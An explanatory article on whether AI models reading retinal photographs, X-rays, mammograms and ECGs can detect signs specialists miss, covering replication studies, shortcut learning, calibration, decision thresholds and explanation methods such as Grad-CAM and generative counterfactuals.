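# Learning diagnosis from AI: whether machines can teach specialists new signs, and how far to trust findings no one can yet check

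## What it means for a machine to know something a specialist does not

A computer model can use a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to tell with fair accuracy whether a patient is a man or a woman. Retina specialists cannot readily do this from the same photograph, as Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*.

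The model is a neural network, a program that adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Such networks also read X-rays, tissue slides and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Much of the time they do what a specialist could also do. Sometimes, though, a model's output carries information about the patient that no specialist can get from the same data. Such an output is an unseen finding. Saying that the model "knows" something here means only that its output corresponds more closely to a fact about the patient than a specialist's judgement does. This can be true even if nobody can say which feature of the image the output depends on.

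A patient's sex is easy to check, but a weak heart or a tumour that will cause symptoms in four years is much harder. Many findings like these remain unverified, meaning that no independent test or later outcome has yet confirmed them for that patient. Specialists may or may not be able to learn the sign the machine used, and until they do, they have to decide how far to act on a finding they cannot check.

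### What the labels teach

Developers of medical AI commonly train a model to predict what a clinician decided, such as a radiologist's diagnosis from an X-ray. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* objects that this treats the clinician's assessment as the truth, so the model can at best match clinicians. It recommends instead predicting objective outcomes, such as death, or what patients themselves report, such as pain.

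The choice of labels affects whether a model can learn a sign that specialists have missed. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ECGs, 40 of them from patients with a weak heart muscle. The weakness leaves a faint change in the recording that no cardiologist has noticed, and the cardiologists call only 10 of the 40 recordings abnormal. A model trained on their labels is given the other 30 as examples of "normal", so training steers it away from the faint change. If the labels instead come from an ultrasound scan of each heart, all 40 patients count as ill, the faint change predicts the label, and the model can learn it from the same recordings. It can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. For example, if the ward for the sickest patients uses an old ECG machine, the model may learn to recognise that machine's electrical noise.

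Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, trained the same networks on prostate MRI scans with different labels. The scans came from 75 men whose prostates were later removed, and the labels were either outlines that radiologists had drawn on the scans and pathology had confirmed, or outlines from the removed tissue that software had mapped onto the scans. The radiologists' outlines contained about 68% as much tumour volume as the pathologist's, and 11% of the patients had significant cancer but no radiologist's outline. When tested on 40 other men against the pathologist's outlines, the best network design reached an AUC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.87 after training on radiologists' labels and 0.90 to 0.92 after training on tissue labels.

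The order reversed in a separate group of men, with radiologists' labels ahead by 0.84 to 0.81, when the networks were scored against the radiologists' own biopsy-confirmed outlines. This is expected, because a cancer that no radiologist had outlined could not count there. Both gaps are small compared with the spread between patients, however, and one of the four network designs did slightly better with radiologists' labels even when scored against the pathologist's outlines. The study is a pilot and gives the argument only mild support, but it is firmer evidence of how much the radiologists' labels left out.

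A model can also outperform the experts whose labels it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can happen, using simulated experts who write sentences about a fictional world. If the experts make independent errors, the errors cancel. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model got over 80% right, provided it always gave its most probable answer. If the experts know different fields and write mostly about what they know, the model can follow the better-informed source on each topic. It may also combine a fact known only to one expert with a fact known only to another, and so answer a question that neither could.

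Each of these routes needs experts who differ from one another. A radiologist's mistake at the end of a long shift is fairly independent of other radiologists' mistakes, so a model that learns from many of them may well average it out. But when no radiologist can see a sign, they all err in the same direction, and averaging their labels can't correct the error. Applying this to medicine is an inference, since chess and fictional facts are some distance from it, but it explains why a model trained on expert labels learns mostly, though not only, what the experts know.

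### Overlooked, learnable or invisible

A specialist who misses a finding may have been able to recognize it but overlooked it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

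In other cases, the specialist could see the finding after being told what to look for. According to *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, detection depends partly on how much a lesion stands out from its surroundings and partly on what the reader has already learned. A good description adds to what the reader has learned without changing the image. A machine-found sign is a feature that people first notice through a model and then describe so that others can look for it. There are also findings that no expert can see, even with a description.

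Breast screening comes closest to providing a count of how often specialists find no clear sign of a cancer even when they know where to look. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening mammogram and before the next appointment, so reviewers can re-examine the earlier image. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms from 46 Norwegian cases, knowing the biopsy-confirmed location of each cancer. Eight mammograms showed obvious signs at the cancer site and 19 showed subtle or non-specific ones. In the other 19 (41%), the radiologists found nothing there that warranted calling the woman back.

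A larger British series, reported in *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, also found that 41% of tumours (195 of 476) were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Yet its reviewers classed 70% of the mammograms as normal or benign, because many of the visible tumours had looked harmless. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave Swiss cases to three radiologists without telling them where the cancer was, and mixed in 90 normal mammograms. The radiologists saw no reason for further investigation in 82 of 119 cancers (69%). The gap between 69% and 41% fits the idea that many cancers become visible once the reader knows where they are, though the studies also differ in equipment, readers and definitions.

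A model does not necessarily find what reviewers cannot. The AI system in the Norwegian study marked the correct site in 16 of the 46 cases, but in only one of the 19 where the radiologists saw nothing. Subelack and colleagues report that 13.4% of the cancers without visible abnormalities received an AI score of 50 or more out of 100, the same share as in a reference group of women without cancer, so the score did not distinguish the two groups at that cut-off.

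A raised score may also have little to do with the tumour. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reviewed ten missed cancers with an intermediate or elevated score in women who had earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had marked the cancer in three cases and another region in seven.

*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* provides evidence on the other side. It examined mammograms taken four years before diagnosis on which an AI model had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. For each of the two models studied, radiologists classed 89% of these mammograms as negative or as showing only non-specific signs. The comparison includes only marks that proved correct, so it shows that a model can mark a site where radiologists see little or nothing, but not how often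 such marks are right.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define machine-only knowledge as M − H, where M is what a machine knows and H is what humans know. They extracted ideas from M − H in the chess program AlphaZero, and four top grandmasters solved more of the corresponding positions after studying examples. Part of what had looked like machine-only knowledge was therefore learnable, though the grandmasters' initial failures could not have shown which part. Similarly, finding out whether specialists can learn a new sign in a scan requires trying to teach it to them.

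### Where review runs out

Hospitals usually guard against a machine's errors by asking a specialist to check its output, but there can be too much output to check. *Deep learning and artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2018 that the number of images in each examination was rising while the number of radiologists was not. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a program that grades cancer pixel by pixel across a whole slide of prostate tissue, and they say it would take a pathologist an impractical amount of time to grade every gland in that detail. A pathologist could still judge any single gland, so it would help to add staff or to check a random sample, which gives an estimate of the program's error rate.

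Review also fails when no reviewer can judge the finding. Adding more retina specialists doesn't help if none of them can see it, and neither does reviewing only a random sample of such findings. A confirmatory test, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy, can settle whether the finding is right, and so can time, if the disease eventually becomes apparent. Because tests cost money and some of them hurt people, a clinician needs to know how often findings of a given kind turn out to be right.

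### Measuring how often a model is right

Every accuracy figure depends on the study's reference standard, which is the test, expert panel or later outcome treated as the truth, and the choice of standard can decide the result. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used the majority vote of three specialist radiologists, so a model that correctly detected something all three had missed would be marked wrong. The effect is milder in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, which reports an AUC of 0.98 for the system when the truth consists of cancers found at screening and 0.93 when it also includes interval cancers.

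The usual measures are calculated from a table of counts. Suppose the ultrasound-trained model from the invented example reads ECGs from 1,000 new patients, and every patient then has an ultrasound.

| | Weak heart on ultrasound | Normal heart on ultrasound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the ECG | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Model does not flag it | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, 32 of 40 or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, 864 of 960 or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, 32 of 128 or 25%. Even with that sensitivity and specificity, three out of four flags are false because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 24 to 1. In a heart clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give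 160 true flags and 80 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 67%.

These counts depend on where the developer sets the cut-off for a flag. AUC, short for area under the curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score does not change the AUC.

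### From a probability to a decision

A clinician with one patient needs more than an order. If the output is a probability, it should mean what it appears to mean, and this property is calibration. Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the findings to which it gives probability p are correct:

P(finding is correct | model's output = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, about 20 of every 200 patients whose ECGs receive an output of 10% should have a weak heart. A model that gave every patient in the table an output of 4%, the share of the whole group with the condition, would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling which patients have a weak heart, with an AUC of 0.5. A model that is calibrated in one hospital can also be poorly calibrated in another, where the patients or the machines are different.

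Many scores on a scale of 0 to 100 are not probabilities. The AI system in the Swiss study gives each mammogram a confidence score for cancer on such a scale. If 50 meant a 50% chance, at least half of the women scoring 50 or more would have cancer. But 13.4% of cancer-free women score that high, so there would have to be at least as many women with cancer, far more than any screening programme finds. The same product gives a separate risk estimate, in which "high" risk starts at a 1.6% chance of a diagnosis within two years.

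Calibrated trust is a property of the person, not the system. A clinician has it when their reliance on a system matches how often the system is right on cases of the kind at hand. Reliance means how far their decisions follow the system's output, whatever they say about trusting it. A cardiologist who treats every flag in the table as a diagnosis relies on the system too heavily, even if the probabilities behind the flags are perfectly calibrated. Another cardiologist, using a model that exaggerates, may have learned from experience to discount it by about the right amount. Clinicians can gain that experience with visible findings by looking at the picture again. For unseen findings, they need test results and later outcomes, so a clinician who never hears how the flagged patients fared cannot gain it.

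Given a calibrated probability, the decision to act follows from a comparison of harm and benefit. Let H be the harm of acting on a false finding and B the benefit of acting on a true one, both measured against doing nothing and in the same units. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H / (H + B)

If acting on the finding means sending the patient for an ultrasound, an unnecessary scan, including its cost and a week of worry, might count as 1 unit of harm, and finding a weak heart early enough to treat it as 19 units of benefit. The threshold for scanning is then a probability of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, that the patient has a weak heart. For a patient at 8%, the expected benefit is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 and the expected harm is 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so the scan is worth doing even though the finding is very probably false and no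 cardiologist can see anything wrong in the recording.

The result depends on the values chosen for H and B and on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. People disagree about H and B, and a patient who dreads hospitals may put H well above 1. If the action were an operation instead of a scan, acting on a false finding would do far more harm, and the threshold would normally rise. If an output of 8% from this model really corresponded to a 3% chance of disease, the expected benefit would fall to 0.57 against an expected harm of 0.97, and following the rule would lead to scans that did patients more harm than good.

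## Studies of stored images and recordings: signals specialists do not see

A rule for when to act on an unseen finding is useful only if the image carries information about the patient. Researchers usually test this with archived images. They pair each image with a fact about the patient, such as their sex, a blood test result or a later heart attack, and divide the patients into groups. They train a neural network on the largest group and use a small tuning group to decide when to stop, because a network with millions of adjustable values eventually begins to memorise its examples. They then measure its accuracy on patients from neither group. They have to keep all of a patient's images in the same group, because a network trained on someone's left eye might do well on the right eye just by recognising the person.

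The data from these held-out patients still come from the same cameras, staff and record-keeping practices as the rest of the archive, so images from another hospital are a harder test. A complete study would also ask specialists the same question about the same images.

If the network beats chance on new patients, and no shortcut explains its success, then the images contain information about the fact it predicts. The result does not show which feature carries that information, or whether acting on it helps anyone. A model may flag pancreatic cancer on old scans that radiologists had read as normal, but the archive cannot show whether earlier treatment would have lengthened those patients' lives. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the method may have missed information that the images contain. Korot and colleagues could not predict age from retinal photographs with software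 that could only sort patients into age bands, although another team had already predicted it to within a few years.

### Sex and age in the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Some were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The team tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 others from EyePACS. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. In UK Biobank, they predicted age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years from guessing the average age for everyone.

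The other predictions were much weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the average error for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) was 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg from guessing the average for every patient. A separate network predicted who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, though the test group had only 150 events. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Since a network can read age from the retina quite accurately, much of this forecast may rest on the patient's age, which the doctor already knows.

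Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists only to describe which parts of the eye the networks' attention maps highlighted, not to guess anyone's sex or age. The claim that specialists cannot see the signal rested on general professional experience.

Korot and colleagues trained their network without writing code, on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from later UK Biobank participants and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In 108 of the Moorfields photographs, disease affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right on 69.4% of those and 85.4% of the other 144. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore came from eyes with foveal disease, and the change of hospital and camera seems to have had little effect. Korot and colleagues infer that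 the network uses the fovea, though other damage in the same eyes could also have caused the errors.

A Japanese group started instead from features that people can name. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) used software to help take 42 measurements from each photograph. These cover the angles of the main blood vessels, the position of the fovea relative to the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the shape of the disc, and the colour at nine places. A regression formula combines the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The method's AUC for predicting sex was 0.78 in adults in their twenties and 0.80 in people over 40. On average, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc.

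In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to the study of people in their twenties. They trained their own network, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time, and used it to test possible explanations, including one from genetics. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classed their photographs as male, but it classed 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female.

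Dieck and colleagues then moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the output in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half. The team marked the disc and fovea on 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these features did not separate the sexes. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly, the team noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between men and women. Yamashita's group had reached a similar conclusion from earlier research on the shape of the eye.

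For the reply, Dieck and colleagues also tested people directly, using an online quiz with a tutorial on the vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, which was slightly but reliably better than guessing and far below the network. The best scored around 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. But a short online tutorial is weak teaching, so the scores do not set a limit on what a trained ophthalmologist could learn to see.

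Comparisons across these studies easily go wrong because some report AUC and others report accuracy, the share of photographs classified correctly. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe both their own 80.4% and deep learning's 97% as accuracy. But the 97% is Poplin and colleagues' AUC, and the Japanese group's methods section also names AUC as the measure. Neither figure can be compared directly with Dieck and colleagues' 82.9%, which is an accuracy. The two measures can differ a good deal even for the same network. Korot and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. By AUC, Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements fall well short of the best networks, and the group accepts that the measurements may miss some of the differences between the sexes. Their AUC of 0.80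 comes from healthy eyes on a single Japanese island, and they say the method still needs testing elsewhere. If the result holds up, features that people can name contain part of the signal, though a human reader would have to combine many small differences by eye to use it.

### Where replication stands

Dieck and colleagues complained in 2020 that the Google team had not shared its model. Other groups have therefore trained their own networks. Doing so tests whether the signal exists, but not whether the original model works elsewhere.

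The largest recent attempt, by Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) in *The German National Cohort*, used good-quality photographs from 45,247 adults to train and test seven standard network designs. The average error for age was between 2.96 and 3.18 years, slightly better than in the original study. The AUC for sex was between 0.90 and 0.92, clearly below the 0.97 in Poplin and colleagues' study, though Roa and colleagues call their results comparable.

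The Google team trained on more than ten times as many photographs, which may explain part of this gap, but archive size can't be the whole explanation. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from a Swiss eye clinic whose archive held 135,667 photographs, nearly as many as the German one. The model's AUC for sex was only 0.80. With three-dimensional scans of the retina's layers, the same clinic's AUC was 0.90. The photographs may have been harder to read because patients at an eye clinic are more likely to have diseased eyes than volunteers in a population study.

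Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, studied only eyes damaged by diabetes and trained on just 2,071 photographs. The network first trained on healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.75, and the other had an AUC of 0.72.

| Study | Photographs used to develop the model | Where the test photographs came from | Result for sex |
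|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1.78 million | Same two sources | AUC 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | Same source | AUC 0.93, 86.5% correct |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | Another hospital | 78.6% correct |
| Roa and colleagues | About 138,000 | Same source | AUC 0.90–0.92, 82–84% correct |
| Delavari and colleagues | 2,071 for training | Same source, diabetic eyes | AUC 0.72–0.75, 66–69% correct |
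| Yamashita and colleagues | 1,653, with hand-measured features | Same source, each eye held out in turn | AUC 0.80 |

By 2026, several groups in different countries had found the signal for sex, and the signal for age was at least as strong in Germany as in the original study. The evidence for blood pressure is weaker. The best German network explained only about 22% of the variation in systolic pressure between people, compared with 36% in the original study. Its average error was smaller than the original network's, at 10.78 mmHg, but the German participants were younger and their blood pressure varied less, so even a poor predictor would have made smaller errors.

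### Shortcuts and the checks that expose them

These results would mean little if the networks had relied on something other than the eye. Dieck et al. mention that colleagues had suggested, not very seriously, that the Google network might be detecting traces of mascara.

A model can appear to detect pneumonia by relying on a shortcut, as an invented example with chest X-rays shows. Suppose an archive combines 1,000 X-rays from a large hospital, where 300 of the patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from a small clinic, where 20 do. Only the hospital's technicians place a metal letter in the corner of each image. A network that diagnoses pneumonia only when the letter is present catches 300 of the 320 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. It correctly clears 980 of the 1,680 people without pneumonia, a specificity of 58%. Its AUC is 0.76, although it uses no information from the lungs.

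Testing the model on images from a third hospital would expose the problem. The AUC would fall to 0.5 if all or none of those images carried a letter, or if the researchers tested the model on the large hospital's patients alone. Held-out images from the same two places would not expose the problem, because the letter predicts pneumonia there too.

Testing a network at an outside hospital exposes only the shortcuts that fail there. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognises the portable machine will look accurate in all of them. A network that uses mascara to identify women would also pass, since women wear it in other cities too.

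Researchers can deal with some shared shortcuts by matching the patients. Delavari and colleagues chose men and women of similar age, ethnicity, severity of eye disease and blood sugar control, so that the network could not identify men by, for example, their worse eye disease. Such matching is rarely exact, and their final set still had 240 photographs from white men and 136 from white women. Researchers can also match patients only on differences that somebody has recorded.

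Masking covers part of an image to test whether the model relies on it. In the pneumonia example, researchers could cover the corner with the letter and see whether accuracy drops, or cover the lungs and see whether it stays the same. In Poplin and colleagues' study, the attention maps for body mass index and diastolic blood pressure (the lower reading) were either uniform or highlighted the circular border of the photograph. The researchers suggest that the signal may be spread across the whole image, but the border might also reflect how the camera was set up or how the patient sat. Masking the border would help to tell these explanations apart.

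Poor images raise a similar doubt. Korot and colleagues also ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it still identified the person's sex correctly in 77.0%. They think it detects variations in brightness too subtle for people to notice. It may, but a cue unrelated to the anatomy of the eye could remain in a blurred photograph just as easily. Yamashita and colleagues' measurements only partly resolve this doubt, because 36 of the 42 are colour values, which the camera and lighting can also affect. The other six describe the anatomy directly, and the differences in vessel position and disc shape show that men's and women's retinas do differ, even if a network also uses other cues.

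### Race in X-rays

One team ran most of these checks on a single signal and still could not explain it. Radiologists know of no reliable sign of a patient's race in an X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a genetic one. They trained on each of three large American archives of chest X-rays and tested on the other two. In all six combinations, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98.

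The signal also appeared in images of other parts of the body. The AUC was 0.91 for X-rays of the hand, 0.92 for the neck and 0.84 for mammograms. For chest CT scans, it was 0.96 within the original archive but fell to 0.87 and 0.90 at two outside hospitals.

The team then tested a series of explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
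| Breast density | Predict race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from the patients' diseases | 0.57–0.61 |
| Bone density | Remove bone density features from the chest X-rays and train a network on them | 0.94–0.96 |

The low figures show that none of those factors alone can explain the networks' success, and the high figure for bone density shows that the networks can succeed without it. Neither kind of test rules out a combination of many cues that are each nearly useless alone, and the 42 measurements of the retina suggest that such combinations can work.

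Banerjee and colleagues also filtered out fine or coarse detail, lowered the resolution and covered parts of the images. The networks could still recognise race from cropped and noisy images, and no single region or level of detail accounted for this ability. Developers therefore cannot remove the signal by blanking out a corner or blurring the image.

A network can pick up a patient's race without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze its internal values and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The AUC was 0.86, so those values already contained a good deal of information about race. This doesn't show that the original network used the information to diagnose disease.

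If it did, errors in the training labels could cause harm. For example, if clinicians at the training hospital had missed a disease more often in Black patients, a network trained on their diagnoses could learn to give any X-ray that resembled a Black patient's a lower score for that disease.

Nobody would notice this from the overall accuracy. If 200 patients had pneumonia, 20 of them Black, and a network caught 10 of the 20 cases in Black patients and 171 of the other 180, its sensitivity would be 50% for Black patients and 95% for the rest, but still 90.5% overall. A radiologist who checks the images one at a time may correct some of the misses, but usually does not know the patient's race and cannot see it on the X-ray, so cannot notice that the misses fall mostly on Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that human oversight is of limited use against this kind of error.

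A hospital can still look for the pattern by comparing error rates between groups in its records, if it records race and has a reliable reference standard. When Banerjee and colleagues wrote, the public regulatory documents for AI products cleared in the United States did not include results for the relevant patient groups.

### Pain in knee X-rays

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the X-rays may contain signs of damage that radiologists' grades leave out. The standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations.

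Researchers in the United States tested the second explanation by changing the label, training a network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others from the same study. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much. The margin of error on that ratio is wide, from 3.2 to 11.8.

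The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

Networks can identify race from X-rays, which complicates this result. If the network recognised Black patients and had learned that they report more pain, adjusting for its score would shrink the racial gap in pain even if their knees were no different. The researchers point out that the score also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier report that a model for assessing the severity of knee osteoarthritis could not identify race, though their own networks could from hand X-rays.

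In a stricter test, the knee researchers trained a network on a set with no Black patients, so it could not have learned to associate being Black with more pain. Its predictions still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the pain gap as the radiologists' grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of knees in the mixed sets, but some of it could come from those networks recognising race. The lower figure is therefore the safer estimate of what the network found in the knee itself.

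The score also predicted later pain. Among patients who began with equal pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse, a typical difference between patients, had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

The researchers then calculated that if doctors used the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade to identify candidates for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would double, from 11% to 22%. Because this calculation used stored records and nobody had an operation as a result, it cannot show whether the additional patients would have had less pain after surgery. The researchers had also not yet tested the network on patients from outside the original study.

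A surgeon could learn little about the evidence behind a particular knee's score. The radiologists' grade and the other features they commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the researchers could not say what accounted for the rest. They masked small circles of the X-ray one after another to map the places that affected the score most, but the map did not identify which features in those places mattered.

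## Turning a model's signal into a sign people can describe

A surgeon could see which places the knee researchers' map highlighted and still not know whether to look there for a rough edge, a pale patch or a narrow gap. People have to describe a machine-found sign in words that another specialist can apply to a new X-ray. That description can fail because specialists apply it differently, or because the property they agree on has little to do with the model's output.

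### Maps of where the signal lies

The knee map is a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used ways to make such a map, uses values inside the network instead of covering parts of the image. It starts at the last stage of the network that still preserves the image's layout. By then the network has reduced the image to a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values wherever one pattern occurs, though the patterns have no names and a doctor might not recognise them.

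Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight. It calculates how much the network's score for the diagnosis would change if the value in each cell rose slightly (the gradient), and averages this over all the cells in the grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative total to zero. If y is the score and A₁, A₂ and so on are the grids:

w_k = average over all cells of ∂y/∂A_k

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

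Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where the first grid holds 4 and the second holds 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the cell is brightly coloured. Where the first holds 0 and the second 3, the value is −0.6, so the cell stays blank.

The resulting map is coarse because a network that takes images 224 pixels wide often ends with grids of 7 × 7 cells, each covering a block of 32 × 32 pixels. In a retinal photograph, a few such blocks can cover the whole optic disc. The map would highlight those blocks whether the network depended on the disc's shape, its colour or the angle of the vessels leaving it. Dieck and colleagues had the same difficulty with their grey square, which led them to the disc but not to the vessel angles.

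A viewer is likely to fill this gap with what they already know. A radiologist who sees the heart highlighted on a chest X-ray may conclude that the network measures heart size, when it is responding to a pacemaker wire that crosses the heart.

Maps can also fail at the simpler job of showing which part of an image a model uses. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed at the bottom. One model relied on the object and another on the caption. Fifty people recruited online tried to tell which model was which from saliency maps, and only 52% got it right, when guessing would give about 50%. They were almost always right when they instead saw scores for how much each model depended on the ideas of "caption" and "object". The participants were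 not doctors, and the maps came from two methods other than Grad-CAM, but telling a caption from an object is much easier than telling apart two features of the same knee.

### Images altered until the answer changes

A counterfactual is a version of an image altered so that the model's answer changes. Comparing it with the original can show which feature affects the answer, as well as where that feature is. But the model may also change its answer after pixel changes too small for a person to notice, and people can't learn a sign from those. The alterations therefore have to come from a program that produces realistic images.

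In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied a program of this kind, called StylEx, to eight prediction tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye and chest X-rays.

The team first trained a network to make each prediction. They then trained a second network, the generator, to rebuild each image from a list of numbers. Training penalized the generator if the rebuilt image looked different from the original, and also if the first network gave a different output for it. The second penalty matters because a generator trained only for likeness could leave out a faint detail that the prediction depended on.

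Next, the team's software raised and lowered each number in turn, rebuilt the image and recorded how much the prediction changed. It kept the numbers that changed the prediction by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then looked at images with each of these numbers raised and lowered. The clinicians described what changed, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the prediction.

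Some of the changes were textbook signs. Spokes appeared in the lens as the prediction of cataract rose, retinal arteries narrowed with the prediction of high blood pressure, and the heart grew larger with the prediction of an abnormal chest X-ray. This suggests that the method can recover real signs.

Other changes suggested that the network was using shortcuts. In photographs of the front of the eye, thicker eyeliner made the network more likely to predict low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It also made the network more likely to predict that the person was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the network was probably using make-up as a clue to sex and age.

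A subtler case involved the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that is more common in older people. A thicker ring made the model less likely to predict poorly controlled diabetes, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the ring would mislead a doctor at a clinic that kept its sickest patients.

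The panel could describe a change correctly and still not explain it. When the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs in a chest X-ray, the model gave a lower probability that the patient was Black. The panel first thought of bedside X-rays, on which the collarbones tend to sit higher. But they expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because their hospitalisation rates are higher, and that would have raised the probability. They then suggested that this archive might have had an unusual mix of patients. That explanation fits the result, but the panel came up with it afterwards.

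Another chest X-ray feature is exposure, but the direction of its link to the model's prediction is uncertain. Lang and colleagues link darker, over-exposed images to a prediction of "abnormal" in their results section, but link under-exposed images to it in their abstract and discussion. Either link could arise because bedside X-rays vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients.

A correct description may also cover only one of several ways a model can make the same prediction. More conspicuous bones made Lang and colleagues' network more likely to predict that a patient was Black, and denser bones would look more conspicuous. That network may use the bones, but Banerjee and colleagues' networks predicted race nearly as well without bone density.

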